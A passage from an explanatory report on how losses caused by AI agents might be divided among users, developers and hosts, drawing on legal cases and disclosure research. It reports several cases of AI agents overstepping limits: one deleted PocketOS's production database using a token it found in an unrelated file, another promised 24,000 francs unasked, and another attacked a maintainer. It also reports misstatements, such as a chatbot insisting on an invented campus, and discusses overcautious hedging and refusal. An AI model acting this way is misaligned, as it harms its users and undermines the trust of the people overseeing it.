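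An unauthorised step counts as joint planning if it still serves the user's goal, and as drift if it doesn't. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first, but doesn't affect this classification. An incident can also change type. The agent that attacked a software maintainer began with its operator's goal of contributing code, and moved towards drift when it wrote the attack.

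Yao would then judge developers by whether they had built a "reasonable agent", which has four duties:

- **Confirmation.** It has a confirmation step before every high-risk action.
- **Transparency.** It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone may rely on its advice.
- **Grounding.** It checks during long or sensitive tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- **Logging.** The company keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and gaps in them count against it.

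Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already have approval controls for risky technical operations, such as running commands. The standard would extend these controls to spending money and making promises. A user who knowingly turned them off could bear a larger share of the loss, but only for the kind of risk the setting described.

### Dividing the Davos loss

Sebastian Heyneman gave the agent a goal, and the agent probably promised the 24,000 francs as a step toward it, since sponsorship is a common way onto a conference stage. Yao therefore treats the promise as joint planning. Booking a ski holiday in Davos would have looked more like drift. The promise had legal consequences, and the agent made it while Heyneman slept. On this analysis, Shortwave may be liable for letting the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step, and Heyneman would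 share the loss if he had knowingly given the agent broad power to pay or sign.

Yao doesn't give percentages for the shares, and they can't be worked out from the public facts. If the prompt was "spend nothing without asking me," a jury could reasonably assign Shortwave the whole 24,000-franc loss. If it was "do whatever it takes," the jury might assign Heyneman half. The businessman in Switzerland also had some control, since he could have asked for a signature before counting on a sponsor.

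### Problems with treating an agent as a contractor

A plumber who floods the neighbours can be sued and may have insurance, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. Yao assigns the agent's liability to the developer, comparing the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools and no limits on their use. But a shop that sells a plumber a wrench with no defects does not pay for the flood. A court would need a separate reason to make the developer pay, such as the developer's failure to add an inexpensive spending cap.

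The contractor comparison can also count against the user. Clients can be liable for hiring a contractor they should have known was incompetent. In *Majestic Realty v. Toti* (1959), New Jersey's supreme court raised the possibility, without deciding it, that a client who hires a contractor unable to pay for the damage should pay instead. An AI agent can never pay, so a court that adopted this idea could make the user bear the loss.

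The contractor rule is also limited to wrongs against strangers, such as the flooded kitchen, and doesn't cover promises. Estate agents and lawyers are often independent contractors, but they can still bind their clients to a deal if they have authority. Calling the Davos agent a contractor would therefore not release Heyneman from the sponsorship.

The comparison with a frolic is even weaker. Employers escape liability for a frolic because the employee was pursuing private purposes. An AI agent that misunderstands its task has no private purposes, so it is more like a delivery driver who gets lost while still at work.

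Yao's four questions don't depend on these comparisons, and a court could use them to assess comparative fault directly. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that the company most likely to be sued controls the log. If important entries were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the company's case.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, posted his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the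 company that hosted the data.

The agent did this with an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. He blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway, which carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

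Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's side in the post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway extended the delay to that interface within days.

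Railway also held separate disaster backups. In Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), an ABC News article, Crane says the data was restored within 30 minutes after the chief executive stepped in. The remaining loss was a weekend of disruption, during which PocketOS helped its customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails.

All three companies could have reduced the risk. PocketOS could have kept an independent backup and stored the token more safely. Cursor could have required approval for deletions, though commands sent to outside services take many forms and some are hard to recognise. Railway only had to apply an existing delay to another interface, so it looks like the cheapest avoider of permanent data loss. In US federal courts, PocketOS could not use Railway's later repair to prove fault, but it could use the repair to show that a delay had been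 feasible if Railway disputed that.

If Railway bore the whole loss, Cursor would pay nothing, although its agent chose the deletion. Comparative fault could make both companies pay. If the weekend cost PocketOS $20,000 and a jury assigned 50% of the fault to Railway, 30% to Cursor and 20% to PocketOS, PocketOS would recover $16,000, provided its contracts with the two companies allowed the claims. The rental businesses had no control over any of this, and their most direct claim would be against PocketOS.

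### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver who had been warned and the maker of the system he was supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while distracted by his phone, with the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

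Tesla relied on its owner's manual and on prompts shown when a driver turned on Autopilot. These told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to Quimbee's case summary. The victims' side argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it in unsafe conditions and it did too little to check that they were paying attention, according to the law firm WSHB.

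In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, including $59 million for Benavides Leon's family (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025), so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are not reduced to match its share of the blame. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

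Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-backed group, argued that the company had done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, and pointed to the driver's 67% share (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). With that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict overturned, still listed the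 appeal as pending in August.

The verdict is less encouraging for an agent's user than its size suggests, because the winners were bystanders, while a user who loses their own money is in the driver's position. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver who sued Tesla with 67% of the blame would collect nothing in most states. With the same share of the blame for a $31,000 loss, a user would recover $10,230 in California and nothing in states that cut off compensation at half the blame. Florida itself adopted such a limit in 2023.

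### Levels of autonomy

Autopilot is a Level 2 system on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as one city, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

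Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a comparable scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), based on the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An agent with a confirmation step makes the user an approver. Heyneman was at most an observer of the Davos agent, and he could not observe it while he was asleep. The scale treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a developer could limit a very capable agent to actions the user approves.

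If losses were divided only by control over the task, the user's share would fall at each level. But users often choose the level themselves, and someone who switches from approver to observer to save time is still exercising control over the risk. A fair division would have to consider both kinds of control, as well as how clearly the developer explained the change.

British law on automated vehicles assigns responsibility according to whether a person has to monitor the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to watch it or the road in order to step in immediately. While the car is driving itself, the person in the seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company that obtained its authorisation is responsible to the regulator for its safety. The person becomes responsible again if the car asks them to take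 over and gives them enough time to do so. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people first, including the person in the driving seat, and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer owes the person in the driving seat nothing if the accident happened wholly because they carelessly let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

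A similar rule for AI agents would protect users whenever a company sold its agent as something they did not need to watch. It would be harder to fund, because the British scheme covers injury and property damage and relies on compulsory motor insurance, while few people have insurance for the errands they would give an agent.

### The human as a liability shield

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that people often have control in name only. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even though the makers designed most of what went wrong. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to take over in a situation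 they did not understand.

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider 2024) applies the objection to AI liability. A company may put a person "in the loop" to operate the product, to catch its errors, or to take the blame. Manufacturers have long defended themselves by pointing to human error, and each new supervisory task creates another possible human error for them to blame. Contracts then require consumers to supervise systems that they "do not and cannot understand." Tschider proposes legislation that would shift responsibility to the people outside the loop who design, test and govern the system.

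For example, an agent might ask for approval 50 times a day. Each approval creates a record that the user agreed, which improves the developer's legal position even if the requests are too frequent for anyone to read. The calculation above assumed that users catch 90% of mistakes at a confirmation step. If the true figure is far lower, clicking to approve is poor evidence that the user had control.

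Supporters of dividing losses can reply that this is an argument for measuring control properly. A user should bear a share of the loss only for a step they could understand, had time to consider and could stop. Yao's transparency duty applies this idea by shifting blame for the user's failure to check back to a developer that hides uncertainty. The Tesla jury also assigned the company some of the blame despite its warnings, although it put two-thirds on the driver.

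Shifting the entire loss away from users would ignore the control that some of them have. For example, the software company PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it. A court could make such users bear a share of the loss and still require the developer to prove that an approval was meaningful. Approving "Continue with the Davos booking?" would not shift any of the loss to Heyneman, but approving "Promise 24,000 francs for a corporate sponsorship?" probably would.

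## The view that losses should follow what the agent said

An approval shows that the user had control only if the agent described the action accurately. The fifth view applies the same idea to everything the agent or its seller tells the user about what the agent can do. If either overstated what the agent could do and the user reasonably believed it, the seller pays for the resulting loss. If the agent gave a clear and specific warning and the user went ahead, the user bears the loss.

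Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on a chair. The agent replies, "I'll check the full price, including delivery, before I pay," and then pays $900 without checking. On this view, the agent's seller owes the user for the overspend. Suppose instead the agent replies, "This shop adds delivery after payment, so the total could reach $300. Should I go ahead?" A user who agrees bears the extra $100. A line in the terms saying the agent may make mistakes wouldn't change either result, because it contains no information about this shop.

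Such capability signals can come before, during or after a task. "I've cancelled your subscription" is among the easiest to judge, because the user can check the account. But the seller owes only the losses that the false statement caused. If an agent overspends by $700 on a chair and then reports that it kept to the budget, the report did not cause the overspend. But if the report made the user miss the deadline for returning the chair, the seller would owe the lost refund.

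### Negligent misrepresentation

American tort law has a similar claim, and it covers lost money, which most tort claims do not. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose elements Yao summarises, the user must prove four things:

- The company supplied false information, in the course of its business, for someone else's guidance.
- It failed to take reasonable care over that information.
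- The user justifiably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

The section covers guidance in "business transactions", so a court that reads it literally could reject a claim from someone furnishing a living room. Some states narrow the claim further. Illinois, for example, allows claims for pure economic loss only if the defendant is in the business of supplying information, and a developer could reply that it sells software whose messages are incidental.

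A user whose claim succeeds recovers the money they lost by relying on the agent's statement, rather than the amount it would take to make the statement true. For example, a user who relied on a false total of $200, paid $900 for a chair and can resell it for $600 has lost $300.

Reliance is justifiable if the user had no good reason to doubt the statement. The Restatement lets a victim of fraud rely on a statement of fact without investigating it, unless the falsehood is obvious. In one of its examples, which the US Supreme Court repeated in *Field v. Mans* (1995), a buyer can't justifiably rely on a seller's word that a horse is sound when the horse in front of them has only one eye. The Restatement is stricter about careless misstatements, and bars a claim by anyone who was negligent in relying on one. A user who approves a "$200 order" on a screen that also shows a $900 total would probably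 lose the claim.

### Express warranty and sales talk

A user can also sue on the seller's promise. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller of goods creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about them that becomes part of "the basis of the bargain." The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, and it is liable even if it took every care. Even if the Code does not cover agents, ordinary contract law enforces specific promises. The fifth view is closer to warranty than to negligence because it shifts the loss to the company whenever the claim was false, however careful the company was.

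An agent's assurances may come too late to be part of the bargain. A claim in an advertisement comes before the user subscribes, while the agent's own assurances usually come months later. The Code's official comment allows a later assurance to modify the contract, but a developer's terms may say that nothing the agent writes can do so.

Neither claim covers mere sales talk. In *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons* (1918), a company had bought the patents and tools for making a vacuum cleaner after hearing lavish praise of the machine. Judge Learned Hand held that the praise could not support a claim for deceit because it was the kind of talk that "no sensible man takes seriously." But the sellers had also said that nobody had yet put the cleaner on the market, and Hand sent that statement to a jury because it was a statement of fact. It also mattered to Hand that the buyers could test the machine themselves,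 since a buyer who has to depend on the seller's judgement may be entitled to rely on an opinion.

Calling an agent "your brilliant new assistant" is sales talk, while saying it "never spends above your limit" is a claim of fact. "I can handle your travel" falls in between. It sounds like ordinary encouragement, but the user has few ways to test it before handing over the trip, which is a reason to hold the seller to it.

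### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied within that period. Air Canada refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

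British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, because the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another or why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

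Users can draw only limited conclusions from the case, for two reasons. First, Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those terms could have protected it. Second, the award came close to enforcing the chatbot's promise. Moffatt would not have flown at full fare but did take the flights, and a US court following the Restatement might have asked whether they were worth less than their price. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

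### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading American decision on disclaimers is about defamation, not lost money. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary containing a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's funds. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

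The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, recounts that OpenAI had warned generally that ChatGPT might be inaccurate. ChatGPT had also warned Riehl that it could not open the document he linked to and that the lawsuit was filed after its training data ended. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had a copy of the real complaint, and worked out within about 90 minutes that the story was false.

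OpenAI also won because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and because he had not shown that OpenAI was careless. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would invent things. According to the extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the court replied that this standard would be strict liability, since no amount of care could satisfy it. A user suing for negligent misrepresentation could get the same answer, which is one reason supporters of the fifth view might prefer a rule like warranty.

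ChatGPT's warning that it could not open the document is the kind of statement about its abilities that earns credit under this view. But ChatGPT then supplied a summary, and a reader could conclude from it that the warning no longer applied, as a person might if a colleague said "I can't find the file" and then came back with a report on it. For someone less experienced than Riehl, the later and more confident statement should probably count for more.

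Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. In a pending case with a less sceptical audience, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over an AI-written search summary that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result and that it lost at least $110 million. The summary appeared beside cited sources, which made it look reliable.

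### Mata v. Avianca and professional users

Courts expect more of professionals. In Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca, his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Yao notes that the court faulted them for abandoning their role as gatekeepers, both by submitting the cases and by defending them after others questioned whether they existed.

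Later sanctions have been larger. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 over a brief with false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

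These cases settle what the lawyers owed the court but leave open whether a lawyer could recover the fine from the developer. Similarly, a user may owe a merchant and still have a claim against someone else. The lawyer's own duty to check would make justifiable reliance hard to prove. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citations was a weak check, though a false confirmation is a more specific misstatement than the original citation.

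Yao uses a comparison with prescription drugs to support leaving the checking to a lawyer whom the system has properly warned. A drug manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may have no separate duty to warn the patient, because the law expects the doctor to pass on what matters.

### The DoNotPay order

Regulators can act on exaggerated claims without waiting for a user to prove reliance. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. The FTC also challenged narrower claims, including that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address.

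DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

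A court hearing a private lawsuit might treat "robot lawyer" as sales talk. The FTC treated the comparison with a human lawyer as a claim that needed proof, and it did not have to show that any particular customer had lost a case. This approach suits claims about reliability because the company must have evidence before it advertises, whereas a private user has to find that evidence afterwards, often in the company's own records.

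### Rulings on agents in 2026

On 4 August, the federal Ninth Circuit issued the most important American ruling of 2026 on an AI agent that takes actions. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, while only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and obtained an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

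The appeals court lifted the injunction, holding that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The ruling came at an early stage and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. A user could therefore count as the one who accessed Amazon's computers and still sue Perplexity over a false statement about the purchase.

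A Chinese court dealt more directly with a system's statements about itself. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the system invented a campus. When Liang objected, it insisted that the campus existed, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, according to Sixth Tone. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

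The court held that AI has no legal standing and so cannot make a binding promise. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that, on the court's reasoning, AI cannot act as the provider's representative either. According to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, the output was a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered damage.

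This decision is partly compatible with *Moffatt*, though it seems to be the opposite. In *Moffatt*, Rivers held that the airline had been careless about information on its own refund policy, which it could have checked against one web page, not that the chatbot had made a contract. No developer can check every answer about every university this way. But a developer can compare an agent's report of what it has just done with the agent's own log, so such a report is more like the refund policy.

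### If any hedge protects the seller

Suppose an agent tells a business that it is 95% reliable on a set of 100 tasks. Twenty fail at a cost of $200 each, for a total loss of $4,000. The agent disclosed a 5% failure rate, so the business bears the $1,000 loss from five failures. The seller pays $3,000 for the other 15, or $200 for each percentage point by which the agent overstated its reliability.

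The seller pays nothing if its agent understates its chance of success. If the agent accurately states 80%, the business bears the full $4,000 loss, and it bears the same loss if the agent states 50%. A warning that any task may fail is in effect a statement of 0%, so a seller that attaches it to every task will never pay. Goldman's blog raises a similar worry about *Walters*, that this whole kind of lawsuit is pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims.

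Sellers have a reason not to hedge too much, since customers may stop using the agent. Suppose each success is worth $60 to the business. At the true success rate of 80%, delegating is worth an average of $8 per task before the seller's fee (0.8 × $60 minus 0.2 × $200). If the seller stated a rate of 50% and the business believed it, the business would expect to lose $70 per task and would do the work itself. The break-even rate is about 77%, so the seller has little room to understate. This check disappears if users ignore the warnings or if every competitor attaches the same one.

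A second approach penalises errors in both directions. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable measure for weather forecasts in 1950. The score for each task is the square of the difference between the stated chance of success, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The scores are added up, and a lower total is better.

| Stated reliability | Seller pays | Business bears | Brier total for 100 tasks |
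|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,000 | $0 | 20 |
| 95% | $3,000 | $1,000 | 18.25 |
| 80% (accurate) | $0 | $4,000 | 16 |
| 50% | $0 | $4,000 | 25 |

The accurate statement has the lowest total, and the heavy hedge now does worse than the overstatement. An app store could publish these scores, or a contract could tie part of the seller's fee to them.

The measure also rewards warnings that distinguish one task from another. Suppose 75 of the tasks are bookings, of which three fail, and 25 are bill reviews, of which 17 fail. An agent that states 96% for the bookings and 32% for the bill reviews lowers its total to about 8.3. These separate estimates are also far more useful to the business, which can keep the bill reviews for itself and avoid $3,400 of the $4,000 loss.

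Courts could apply a rough version of this test by checking the log, without any arithmetic. A warning that appeared on only 25 of 100 tasks, most of which failed, should shift the loss to the user. The same warning on all 100 should not, because it gave the user no reason to treat the failed tasks differently. The court in *Walters* mentioned general and specific warnings together, so it did not have to decide whether the general ones would have been enough on their own.

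Advertising can also limit the effect of hedging. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a disclaimer of an express warranty has no effect if a court cannot reasonably reconcile it with the warranty, though a written contract may exclude earlier spoken promises. A seller that advertises "95% accurate" could not easily cancel that claim with "results may vary." The law firm Quinn Emanuel likewise doubts that disclaimers will defeat most defamation claims while companies market AI tools as powerful and accurate research assistants.

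### If any confident statement creates liability

The opposite rule would make agents too cautious. Suppose an agent gets 99 of 100 tasks right but, to protect its seller, tells the user to check them all. At $5 a check, the user spends $500 to avoid one $200 loss. An agent might also refuse work it could do well, and users would lose the benefit of that work without ever seeing a mistake.

Even an accurate seller would face some liability under the 95% rule, because failures vary by chance. If an agent is 95% reliable and its failures are independent, more than five of 100 tasks will fail about 38% of the time. The seller would pay an average of about $171 per 100 tasks. It could add $1.71 to the price of each task or, more cheaply, have the agent claim only 90% reliability. Measuring the rate over 10,000 tasks would reduce the average payment to about $17 per 100, because the failure rate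 varies less over more tasks.

Pooling makes it less obvious who receives the money. If the 100 tasks belong to 100 different people, 20 of them lose $200 each, and none can tell whether theirs was among the five disclosed failures. The simplest solution is to divide the seller's $3,000 equally, so that each recovers $150 and bears $50. Ordinary courts would struggle to do this because they usually hear one loss at a time, and a single failure does not prove that a claim of 95% was false. To prove that, the user would need the results of many other people's tasks, which the developer holds. Statements about a particular task don't have this problem, because "I checked the delivery charge" is true or false regardless of how other people's tasks turned out.

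All of this assumes that a model can estimate its own reliability. If it cannot, the seller could still publish rates from its own tests and have the agent quote them.

A seller that fears both kinds of liability could instead have the agent say nothing about its abilities. The Davos agent may have worked this way, since press accounts mention neither a claim that it could negotiate safely nor a warning that it might promise money. Taken literally, the fifth view doesn't cover cases where the agent said nothing. Its supporters could treat starting a task without comment as a claim to be able to do it within the user's instructions, much as a decorator who accepts a job implies that they can paint. The seller would then pay unless the user had received a warning specific enough to act on.

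## Whether disclosures change how far people rely on AI

Three of the five views depend on how warnings affect users. The argument that warned users accepted the risk assumes that warnings inform them, and the case for making developers pay is stronger if warnings prevent no losses. Assigning losses according to what the agent said assumes that users act on a statement about their own task.

In experiments, people respond far more to capability signals, such as "I couldn't confirm the delivery charge," than to general disclosures, such as "It can make mistakes." But the best experiments are about answers and advice, not payments or bookings.

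### The older debate about mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against disclosure in a 2011 article and a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). US law requires companies and professionals to disclose information about mortgages, surgery, privacy and much else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this rarely works, because it fails unless lawmakers ask for the right information, companies present it usefully, and people read, understand and apply it. If 60% of the people who reached each of four steps (noticing, reading, understanding and acting) completed it, only 13% would complete all four.

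They doubt that plainer wording would help much, because the risk itself is still complicated and each disclosure competes for attention with all the others a person sees that day. They also think disclosure can do harm by letting lawmakers put off better rules and giving companies a defence.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

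Critics reply that the failures don't show that every kind of disclosure is ineffective. In a 2015 review of the book, the legal scholar Ryan Bubb argued that the best design for disclosures was still an open question. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse had already tested one promising design at a payday lending chain. When people about to borrow saw a short explanation of how a loan's fees would add up in dollars over several months, their borrowing fell by about a tenth over the next four months.

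Disclosure can also change how sellers behave. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. However, Daniel Ho and colleagues showed in 2019 that this estimate does not hold up with better data, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had raised hospital admissions across Southern California before the grades were introduced.

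If developers had to publish how often their agents exceed a budget, journalists and comparison sites could use the figures even if few users read them. That might improve agents, but it would not show that a particular user knew the risk.

### Lower trust and calibrated trust

A disclosure that reduces borrowing by a tenth is beneficial only if the people who stop borrowing are those the loans would have harmed. Similarly, a warning about AI can make people reject its good work along with the bad, so less reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

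Suppose an agent proposes 100 purchases, 80 good and 20 bad. Each good purchase the user accepts saves $5 worth of time, and each bad one costs $10.

| | Good purchases accepted (of 80) | Bad purchases accepted (of 20) | Ratio of the two rates | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 1.0 | $180 |
| Same warning on every purchase | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 1.0 | $120 |
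| Warning on doubtful purchases | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 2.25 | $280 |

The warning on every purchase prevents six bad purchases but also 24 good ones. The user becomes more cautious without getting better at telling good purchases from bad, so the ratio stays at 1.0. Someone who surveyed users only about their trust in the agent would find that it fell and might count the warning as a success.

A general warning can sometimes reduce the user's losses. If each bad purchase cost $40, the user would lose $360 without a warning and $240 with the general one, but would do even better to stop using the agent.

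Experimenters often make the AI wrong half the time so that they can observe enough errors. Almost anything that reduces reliance on such a system looks helpful, but the same reduction could be harmful with an agent that is right nine times in ten.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning much like those on consumer chatbots. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. The explanation appeared with or without a prominent notice reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

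The title slightly overstates the result. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a student changing their mind or doubled them. The students also ignored most of the advice, which left little room for a warning to reduce their reliance. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial could not show whether the students who changed their minds were right to do so.

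*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most favourable result for a general warning. In the study, 400 American crowdworkers answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing good or bad advice that the researchers had produced with GPT-4o. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context.

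On the logic questions, the reminder made people's reliance better calibrated, not just more cautious. People who saw it followed good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 44% of the time, a ratio of 1.62. For people who saw no reminder, the figures were 66% and 56%, a ratio of 1.17. Chance alone would produce a difference in the ratio this large about 4% of the time.

This result is also fragile. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions and scored each in four ways, and only this one of the 12 comparisons of the ratio was significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The group with the reminder also did not get significantly more questions right. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message they see every day, and their participants saw it only four times.

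General warnings can also change what people think of AI without changing what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning that AI is an unreliable source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. Across the 18 studies the paper reviews, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, though they are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt.

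Todkar (2026) suggests in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers create overconfidence. The paper is a student's exploratory survey of 52 people, who gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, compared with 3.26 for the banner, so the question probably measured something else.

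Todkar's survey cannot show that a disclaimer made anyone overconfident, because Todkar asked people how much they trusted each paragraph and never gave them wrong advice to act on. The subtitle's claim of overconfidence rests on a few written comments, such as one from a respondent who found an AI more trustworthy because it seemed aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible and worth testing.

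A company's advertising may undermine its own warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the business that posts a disclaimer also promotes the system as reliable, which invites users to assume that somebody has already checked its answers. For example, a user might sign up for an assistant that "takes care of everything" and then read, probably in smaller type, that it can make mistakes.

### Medical disclaimers since 2022

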